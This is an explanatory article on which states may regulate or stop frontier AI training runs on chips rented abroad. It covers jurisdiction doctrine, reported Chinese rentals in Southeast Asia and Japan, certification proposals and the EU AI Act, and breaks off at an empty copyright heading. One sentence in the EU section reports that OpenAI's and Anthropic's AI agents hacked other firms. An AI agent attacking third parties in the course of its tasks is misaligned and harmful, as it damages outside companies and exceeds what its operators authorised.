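# Jurisdiction over companies and citizens who train frontier AI on computers in other countries

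## Training on rented computers abroad and who has legal authority over it

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Frontier runs, which produce the most capable models, need thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and a company can rent those chips in another country. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct. Several states can each have some jurisdiction over the same rented run, including the company's home state, the state where the data centre is located and the home state of the firm that operates it. Existing law, most of it far older than AI, only partly settles which of these states may regulate the run, which can actually stop it, and whether a government that has accepted an international limit on training is responsible for what its companies do abroad.

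### What a run needs and how a company rents it

Engineers measure the size of a training run in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is the capacity of chips to carry out those operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that advanced models train in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, and that developers often rent this capacity because building a data centre costs so much up front. This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service, and the customer decides what to run on the machines.

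In a typical rental, the developer reserves a block of chips for a fixed period. Its engineers send code and training data over the network, direct the run remotely, and copy out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, when it ends. The chips stay where they are, the developer ships nothing through customs, and its engineers never need to visit.

The developer is the company that designs the model and directs the training run. It may rent computers through a subsidiary (a separate company that it owns), sometimes one in a third country. The operator runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. Some large developers own their data centres and so are also the operators. An exporter supplied the chips, and its government may have attached conditions to the sale. The home state is the developer's country of nationality, and the host state is the country where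 the data centre is located.

Data centre operators are often foreign companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 18% of them, and that these projects account for 48% of the total investment value. The figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

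An invented case makes the roles concrete. A company with its headquarters in state A owns a subsidiary in state B. The subsidiary rents 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips for 90 days in a data centre in state C, from an operator with its headquarters in state D. Nvidia is American, so the United States is the exporting state. If the chips do useful work 40% of the time, the size of the run follows from three lines of arithmetic:

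- 15,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second = 3.375 × 10^19 operations per second
- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.776 × 10^6 seconds
- 3.375 × 10^19 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 operations

Published speeds for the B200 chip differ by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* page lists 2.25 quadrillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives 36 quadrillion for a board of eight chips, or 4.5 quadrillion each. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips part of the work when enough values are zero. Training normally doesn't use this shortcut, so the "dense" figure of 2.25 × 10^15 is the right one here.

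The 40% utilisation rate is an assumption that allows for the time chips lose waiting for data and recovering from faults. At 30% the total would be about 7.9 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% about 1.3 × 10^26. The number format matters more. In FP8, an 8-bit format, the same chip performs 4,500 trillion dense operations per second, so the same rental at 40% utilisation would yield about 2.1 × 10^26. Anyone drafting a limit on the number of operations therefore has to specify how to count operations in different formats.

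The run is physically modest. An eight-chip system draws at most about 14.3 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, so the 1,875 systems in the example need about 27 megawatts before cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, projects that the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips, use 9 gigawatts of power and perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that machine would finish the example's 90-day run in under four hours.

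### The power to make rules and the power to enforce them

International lawyers distinguish between prescriptive and enforcement jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel people to obey that law, through inspections, seizures, arrests or shutdowns. When AI is trained on computers abroad, a state will often have one without the other.

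The classic statement of the difference comes from the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The Permanent Court gave judgment in 1927.

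France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule forbade it. The judges split six to six (*Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*), and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The Court was strict about enforcement, holding that without a rule permitting it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". It gave states more freedom to make rules, allowing a state acting at home "a wide measure of discretion" to extend its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to things people had done abroad. Turkish police could therefore arrest Demons when his ship came to a Turkish port, but they could not have gone to a French port to fetch him.

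Lawyers still accept the limit *Lotus* put on enforcing a state's law abroad, but the freedom it gave states to make rules about conduct abroad has narrowed. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, write that enforcement remains strictly territorial, while state practice on rule-making has moved away from *Lotus* and now requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, is less sure that states need a recognised basis before they legislate, but agrees that they must show a sufficient link. States also rejected the case's result for collisions at sea in later treaties on the high seas.

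In the example, A may therefore make it a crime for its company to carry out the run in C, but A's inspectors may not enter the data centre in C and switch off the chips unless C agrees.

The territorial limit on enforcement still lets A put pressure on people at home. *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (Dodge 2018) discusses a dispute in which the US government sought data that Microsoft held abroad. US courts regularly order people in the United States to produce information from other countries, and foreign governments have not protested as they would against foreign police on their soil. Several governments, including Ireland, filed briefs in the Microsoft case, and none described the warrant as enforcement abroad. By the same reasoning, A could order the developer's directors to hand over the run's records or face a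 fine. An order to halt the run is a harder case because it interferes with an activity that C may have licensed and may want, which gives C more reason to object than the copying of files does.

Lawyers also recognise a third power, the power of courts to hear a case. Dodge and colleagues hold that customary international law, the unwritten law formed by states' consistent practice, barely restricts this power apart from immunities. Ryngaert (2021) disagrees in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*. Their disagreement is secondary for a regulator trying to prevent a training run, because a lawsuit in A's courts still leads to an order that A must enforce at home.

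### The accepted grounds for making rules

The usual modern list of grounds for jurisdiction is in the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and scholars. It is not legally binding, but it carries weight because of how it was drafted. Dodge, who helped write it, reports that the relevant sections cite the practice of more than 50 other countries and were reviewed by US and foreign experts. Ryngaert admires its clarity but finds its treatment of jurisdiction parochial because it too readily replaces international limits with American ones.

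States most often base their claims to jurisdiction on territory. A state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its borders, so C has a clear claim over the chips located there. Oxman points out that a state can claim territorial jurisdiction even if only part of the conduct took place there, as with a fraud that begins in one country and takes effect in another. If engineers at headquarters direct the run, part of the conduct happens in A, so A may have a territorial claim too. Some minimum connection must be required, but nobody has settled what it is. Ryngaert doubts, for example, that clearing a dollar payment through a US bank is enough to bring the whole transaction under US law. A country that merely carried the training run's network traffic would have a similarly doubtful claim.

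Nationality gives a state authority over its own people and companies wherever they act. On this basis, A can claim authority over the developer, B over the subsidiary and D over the operator. A citizen of A who works on the run inside C also remains subject to A's law. A company's nationality is harder to determine, because some states look to where it is incorporated and others to its seat or its controlling owners.

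Under the effects ground, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within its territory. *Lotus* rested partly on this ground, because the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship. The ground fits training awkwardly, because a completed run has produced only a file of numbers, and any harm would come from how somebody uses it. The ground also becomes very broad when the effects are economic or travel over a network. In 2000, for example, a French court ordered Yahoo, a US company with its servers in the United States, to take steps to prevent the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction service. Oxman warns that online material potentially affects every state, so a broad reading would let each state regulate everyone else. A widely used AI model would raise the same difficulty.

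A state may also protect its vital interests against foreigners acting abroad. The protective principle, as reproduced on H2O's *United States v. Campbell* casebook page, covers conduct "directed against the security of the state" or against a limited class of other fundamental interests, such as espionage, counterfeiting and the murder of officials. A government that regards powerful AI as a danger to its survival might want to invoke this principle, but the examples are all acts aimed at a particular state, which a commercial training run is not. The principle would apply more plausibly to a run meant to build a weapon.

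The Restatement has two further grounds, the nationality of the victim and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as piracy and genocide. Neither gives a state much basis for jurisdiction over a training run that has not yet hurt anybody. Ryngaert notes that the "genuine connection" test allows new grounds if states come to accept them, and enough state practice in regulating compute abroad could eventually create one.

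None of the listed grounds for jurisdiction depends on where a machine was made. This is one reason export conditions that still apply to goods and licensees in third countries have caused friction. Oxman records protests by European and Latin American governments against American measures of this kind.

| State | Link to the run | Main ground for making rules | What its officials can reach at home |
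|---|---|---|---|
| A | Headquarters of the developer | Nationality; territory, if staff direct the run from A | Directors, staff, money, records |
| B | Seat of the subsidiary | Nationality; territory, for business done in B | The subsidiary's accounts and contracts |
| C | Site of the data centre | Territory | Chips, building, power supply |
| D | Headquarters of the operator | Nationality | The operator's managers and assets |
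| United States | Source of the chips | Disputed once the chips are abroad | The chip maker and future sales |

### When several states have a valid claim

All of these claims can be valid at once, since any one ground is enough and general international law has no settled order of priority among them. This causes little trouble until, as Oxman puts it, one state forbids what another permits or even requires.

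One proposed answer is to give priority to the state where the conduct occurs, with other states holding back. Another is to weigh each state's interests case by case. The previous Restatement, of 1987, treated such weighing as a binding rule of international law, but the Fourth Restatement dropped it after finding that states do not follow it as a legal duty. Ryngaert once hoped the rule would become established and now concedes that it has not. He found only two decisions supporting it, one German and one American, while the European Court of Justice declined to limit European competition law in this way in 1988. He still thinks judges could derive a duty of restraint from broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality. The company in the example could then argue for restraint in court, but it would have no rule to rely on in advance.

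In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), which Ryngaert discusses, British reinsurers argued that they already answered to British regulators. The US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law anyway, reasoning that the two countries' laws did not conflict. By that reasoning, if C merely allows large training runs and A forbids them, their laws do not conflict, because the developer can satisfy both by not training. The developer would be unable to obey both countries only if C required the run or forbade the company to obey A.

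A state that hosts the computers could deliberately obstruct foreign enforcement against companies that train AI there. Governments that objected to American economic regulation have passed blocking statutes, which prohibit their nationals from cooperating with the enforcement of foreign law. Others have let companies sue at home to recover money paid under a foreign judgment. A host state that had courted data centre investment would have an obvious motive to pass similar laws.

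In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Criddle (2024) argues that peoples have a right to choose the laws that govern them, and that a state violates this right when it imposes its own laws on foreigners abroad without their people's consent. He accepts laws for a state's own citizens abroad if those citizens keep their full political rights at home. He also accepts laws that apply norms the other people has accepted, for instance by treaty. He acknowledges that most international lawyers accept wider powers than this. If he is right, A could not unilaterally extend its training ban to a local operator in C, but his objection would not apply to a limit that C had itself accepted.

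A government with a valid claim to jurisdiction may still lack control over the computers. Richardson and colleagues write that, for data centres generally, a government's ability to compel access or restrict the use of compute depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other states.

### What state A has promised

Suppose A has promised other governments that no training run above 10^26 operations will take place. The run in C uses 1.05 × 10^26 operations. Does A's promise cover it?

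The grounds of jurisdiction establish only that A *may* forbid its company to train in C. Whether A *must* do so depends on the wording of its promise and on the law of state responsibility, the rules on when a state answers for a breach. If A promised only that no such run would take place on its own territory, the run in C does not break the promise. If the promise covers A's companies wherever they train, it covers this run, though it is open to argument whether a subsidiary in B counts as A's company. If A promised to take reasonable measures, the run alone would not prove a breach, which would also depend on what A knew and did. If the promise is read literally, as a guarantee that no such run will happen anywhere, A has no power to keep it. If C never joined the agreement, C is not bound by it.

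The difference between these readings may decide whether a limit is worth signing for anyone who fears cheating. A could keep large runs out of its own data centres, where inspectors would look for them, while its company trained the same model in C and copied the weights home over the network. A's government could then truthfully say that no run had taken place on its soil, and a rival would struggle to tell whether A had arranged the run, tolerated it or failed to notice it. Heim and colleagues see the same weakness in their own proposal to regulate AI through cloud providers. They say it depends on adoption by many states, since AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%. The remaining tenth was spread across all other countries, but the run in the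 example needs only 15,000 chips.

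## Documented cases of companies training models in other countries

Several real rentals resemble the invented one. Most of the published cases involve Chinese companies using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but until November 2026 it did not generally stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips elsewhere. These companies avoided a US export control, and none broke a limit on training that China had accepted. These cases are therefore good evidence that companies can move training runs abroad, but weak evidence of what a government would do if its own company evaded a limit that the government had agreed to.

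### Renting, smuggling and running finished models

US export rules controlled the shipment of chips, not their use over a network. Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips even in data centres inside the United States, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, May 2026). The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have taken some steps against this, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. Suppliers still ran some legal risk. In May 2025 the US government warned American companies to take steps to stop customers from training Chinese models on their chips, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025).

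A Chinese account of the law, Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power are rising"), lists three practices that remained unlawful: companies on a US blacklist renting controlled chips without a licence, customers using shell companies or false papers to hide who controlled them, and anyone moving controlled chips from a foreign data centre into China.

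Smuggling cases involve moving the chips themselves. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report. No court has convicted the defendants.

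Companies also rent chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A limit on training would not cover inference, but both can use the same chips, so the size of a rental does not show which one it is for. Data centre staff told the magazine Caijing, whose article Wallstreetcn reprinted, that many Chinese companies now train abroad and run their models at home on less powerful chips, which are good enough for inference. Chinese models also run abroad without their developers renting chips there. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) counts at least 16 providers outside China that offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

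### Malaysia and Indonesia

Huang and Lin report that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Their employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

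The company had previously rented from the same data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to rent through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The subsidiary in state B in the invented example has the same role. This arrangement is close to the concealment on Wallstreetcn's list, but Huang and Lin write that the layers of intermediaries make it hard to tell whether anyone has broken US rules.

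Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it would check whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, under which servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods. China's foreign ministry said that it required Chinese companies to follow local law and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict their cooperation with China. Both statements appear in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). China, the home state, was in effect pointing to Malaysian law, which did not restrict the chips.

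INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented a cluster of similar size in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the deal. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to Aivres, a US server builder. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in all, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Aivres had already found INF Tech as the customer, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech signed. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025.

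Neither company has disputed the outline of this account in its published replies. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with US export controls, and Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers faced the same regulation. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen, so the United States could claim nationality jurisdiction over him, but lawyers considered the deal legal under the rules at the time.

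The evidence on Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, is thinner. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report, relies on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. They said both companies were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The companies typically lease data centres that non-Chinese firms own and operate. Neither company commented, and the report does not give the number of chips used.

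The same report mentions a Chinese rule that bars companies from taking private data out of the country, so training that customises a model on a Chinese client's own data has to stay in China. DeepSeek also trained its models in China, using a large stock of Nvidia chips it had built up before the US bans.

ByteDance later planned a much larger project in Malaysia, using about 36,000 B200 chips in 500 racks that Aolani Cloud would own and operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion. Aolani, which had leased older H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, was operating only about $100 million of equipment at the time, and it was not clear who would pay for the rest. ByteDance was also considering using more than 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia.

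These figures come from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them. The Reuters article *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* adds that ByteDance wanted the cluster for research and development and to meet demand from customers outside China. An unknown share of the cluster would therefore go to inference. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design".

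### Tencent's chips in Japan and Australia

Tan writes that in December 2025 Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported more cautiously that one large customer of the provider, Tokyo-based Datasection, had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of the company's 15,000 Blackwell chips. It reported that people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent.

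Datasection has not confirmed the customer's name. It describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, and its chief executive answered "I don't say yes; I don't say no" when Barron's asked, according to Asianet Newsable. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* found that nearly all of Datasection's revenue from AI infrastructure, 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, came through an intermediary, the Tokyo firm NauNau Japan, so a regulator reading Datasection's accounts would find a Japanese customer.

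Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that the chips are for data centres in Osaka and Sydney. Japan and Australia therefore each have a territorial claim over part of the rental. None of these accounts establishes that Tencent has trained a frontier model on the chips.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios called this a breach of US export rules.

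The alleged purchase of servers would break the US ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. The alleged use of chips in Thailand over a network was ordinarily lawful at the time, unless Moonshot had hidden its identity or otherwise broken the rules to get access. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If he is right, Kimi K3's scores are partly due to American models as well as American chips.

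Moonshot did not respond to Stan's request for comment, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, replied the next day that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and openness, and that China opposed politicizing technology and trade. In the reply that Wallstreetcn quotes, Lin neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

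Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If so, a Chinese company broke a rule of its own state, but that rule restricts the purchase of foreign chips and does not limit how large a model a company may train or where.

A few days after Kratsios's post, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers these export controls, began a review. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets that send chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was not illegal. BIS had built its powers around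 the movement of goods, and it was unclear whether they extended to cloud contracts.

In November 2026, CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference but had also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The report does not mention a signed lease.

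Days later, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Stan (2026) notes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, they concern chips that reached China despite the US ban, so they belong with the smuggling cases.

By then other Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad before the rules changed. Three people told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving foreign Nvidia capacity, that some companies had contacted data centres, and that smaller laboratories were considering the same. The companies feared that a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, would push the US Congress to regulate remote access. BIS acted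 before Congress did. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Companies from other countries

US export controls give reporters and officials a reason to look for Chinese companies that train abroad. An American or European company that rents chips in a friendly country breaks no export ban and attracts less attention, so the public record probably understates how common the practice is.

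In March 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, planned to turn a former television-panel factory in Osaka into a 150-megawatt data centre for AI agents that it was developing with OpenAI. The partners planned to train OpenAI's model further for client companies, according to Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports*. This work would adapt an existing model rather than train a new frontier model, but the site's power supply would be more than five times what the chips in the invented example need before cooling. The model's developer is American and the host state is Japan, so a limit that bound only one of them would raise the same questions as the Chinese cases.

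### Which rentals could support a frontier run

The hypothetical run performs about 7 × 10^21 operations per chip over its 90 days. The table uses the same assumptions to give a rough size for each rental with a known number of chips, treating every chip as a B200. The figure for the unnamed developer assumes eight chips per server and is probably too high, since the developer's chips may have been older.

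| Rental | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 558 | Installed |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | about 2,400 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 536 | Used for training |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | 7,000 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 184 | Under consideration |
| Moonshot, Europe | 8,000 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 161 | Enquiry, mainly for inference |
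| Tencent, Japan and Australia | up to 15,000 | up to 1.05 × 10^26 | 86 or more | Customer unconfirmed |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 36 | Planned |

ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would easily pass the hypothetical limit of 10^26 operations. Tencent would pass it within 90 days only if it had at least 14,300 of Datasection's 15,000 chips and could use both sites for one run. Training in FP8 would double every total, which would put Moonshot's European cluster just over the limit but leave INF Tech far below it. The reports don't say how many chips Alibaba used for training or how many Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand, so those totals can't be estimated.

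Training a frontier model may take well over 10^26 operations. Tan judges that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune (adjust) an existing frontier model but are "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. Taken literally, that means at least 100 times as many, or 230,000 chips, which is more than any rental in the table. Kimi K3 is a reason for caution about that figure, because it came close to the best American models and nobody outside Moonshot has established how many chips it took.

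Southeast Asia is adding data centre capacity quickly. In mid-2025 the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle put the combined capacity of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at nearly 2,000 megawatts, as much as London and Frankfurt combined. In the Malaysian state of Johor alone, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures cited by Wallstreetcn. The Johor figure includes unfinished sites, so it is not directly comparable with Jones Lang LaSalle's, and much of the capacity serves ordinary computing. Tan expects much of the region's new compute to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years.

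Indonesia's government wants to increase the country's data center capacity from 580 megawatts to 1,300, according to Lempp (2026), in *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity*. The Australian company Firmus plans a 360-megawatt site on the Indonesian island of Batam, with access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*. If those chips were only as fast as the B200 and were all used for one training run, the run would reach 10^26 operations in about eight days.

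## The case for control by the country where the data centre stands

The case for leaving control of training to host states starts from the limits on enforcing laws abroad. Only the host state can send inspectors into a data centre, read its electricity meters or cut its power without another government's consent.

### What the host state can do that others cannot

The host country can apply its rules to everyone who uses the site, without having to work out who the customer really is. When the unnamed developer in Malaysia replaced its Singaporean subsidiary with a Malaysian company, it kept renting from the same data centre, so a Malaysian rule on large training runs would have covered both tenants.

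A data centre is hard to hide and slow to move. Somebody in state C has to supply the hypothetical training run with about 27 megawatts of power for 90 days, not counting cooling. The developer can register a subsidiary in another country fairly quickly, but to move the hardware, the operator would have to ship thousands of chips across a border and find another building with enough electricity.

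The host can also act during the training run. If C cuts the power on day 30, the run stops a third of the way through. A home state that hears about the run a year later can fine the developer, but by then the model exists and people can copy it.

However, stopping the machines does not undo the training already done, because developers save copies of a model as it trains. If C waited until day 60, the developer would have a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and could finish the remaining 3.5 × 10^25 in 30 days on the same number of chips elsewhere. Host control therefore limits training only if most countries with enough chips take part. C also needs a reason to act, since it gains from the data centre's business while any danger from the model falls on everyone.

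### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, try to give host states that reason. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or individual projects. Their models are the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. It would work roughly as follows:

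1. States with advanced AI industries set up domestic regulators and help other states to build similar ones.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which agrees minimum standards with the national regulators.
3. Each state writes the standards into its own law.
4. The IAIO checks that the law exists and that the state can reliably enforce it, and certifies the states that pass.
5. Certified states restrict trade with the others.

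Under the trade penalty, certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to it. A stricter version would require states to write these restrictions into their own law before they could be certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Under the stricter version, the penalty would apply automatically, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one major market left, it could set off a chain of departures.

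Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar airlines from countries that fail from operating in the United States. The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that outside assessment can change what governments do, but weaker evidence that the changes achieve their purpose, because, as Trager and colleagues note, trends in money laundering are very hard to measure.

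Officials can also refuse to let an airliner land, whereas a model arrives over a network. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that trade controls would have to develop further. They argue that world trade law, on its face, permits the restrictions, since the main agreements allow measures to protect life, health and essential security if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. But they also note that lawyers dispute whether those agreements cover AI. A ban on every product with uncertified AI in its supply chain could become extremely broad as ordinary companies adopt AI, and governments might hesitate to apply it to a large trading partner.

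### The invented run under certification

Trager and colleagues sketch one way to meet the standards, in which each certified country would require three licences. They give the thresholds as examples and expect the figure for operations to change as training methods improve. The table applies them to the run in C.

| Who needs a licence | Suggested threshold | The invented run | Main conditions |
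|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, for each frontier model | 10^24 operations | 1.05 × 10^26, passing the threshold after about 21 hours | Details of the method, data and hardware in advance; an evaluation of the risks |
| AI company | A total amount of training compute, not specified | The developer | Good security; a record of past compliance |
| Data centre and its operator | 1,000 advanced chips | 15,000 chips | No service to unlicensed companies or projects; an account of all chips bought; reports on frontier training |

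A data centre just over the chip threshold would take about 13 days to perform 10^24 operations and three and a half years to perform 10^26. The third licence would therefore cover any single site that matters to the example's limit.

If C is certified, its regulator learns of the run before it begins. The scheme licenses training without capping it, but states could add a cap of 10^26 operations to the standards, and C would then have to refuse the project. If the operator from D rented out the chips anyway, it would break C's law, even if D's law allowed the rental. If C's regulator ignored the violation, C would risk its certification and the trade that depends on it, which is worth far more than one rental.

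If C is uncertified, nothing directly stops the training run. A and other certified states would refuse to import products made with the model, and the United States would stop sending chips to C. The 15,000 chips already in C would keep working, at least until they needed replacing. The import ban would work only if A found out where its company had trained the model, because the weights reach headquarters by ordinary file transfer. A could require the company to document where it trained every model it sells, which would move the control from the data centre to the point of sale.

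### Regulating at the point of sale

The EU already takes this approach to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its AI Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company can do this by offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot. The Act applies to the run in C only if the developer wants European customers, but in that case it applies even if C has no rules of its own.

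A company has extra duties if its model took more than 10^25 operations to train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that such a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", a risk large enough to affect the EU market or the public widely. The company may argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The invented run would pass 10^25 operations on its ninth day. Even INF Tech's 2,304 chips could pass that threshold in about 56 days.

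The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to estimate the total before the main run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. The Commission could therefore learn of a run in C before C's own government did. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission has someone there to deal with.

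Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, but it has not yet used this power against a major developer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases.

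The Act has a more basic weakness for a state that wants to limit training, because it requires companies to manage the risks of large models but does not forbid training them. The EU could in principle refuse to admit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the developer could still train it in C and sell it outside the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model to another company outside the EU can also avoid a provider's duties by clearly excluding the EU market. If the other company sells a product containing the model in the EU anyway, that company becomes responsible for the model.

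### Copyright and training abroad

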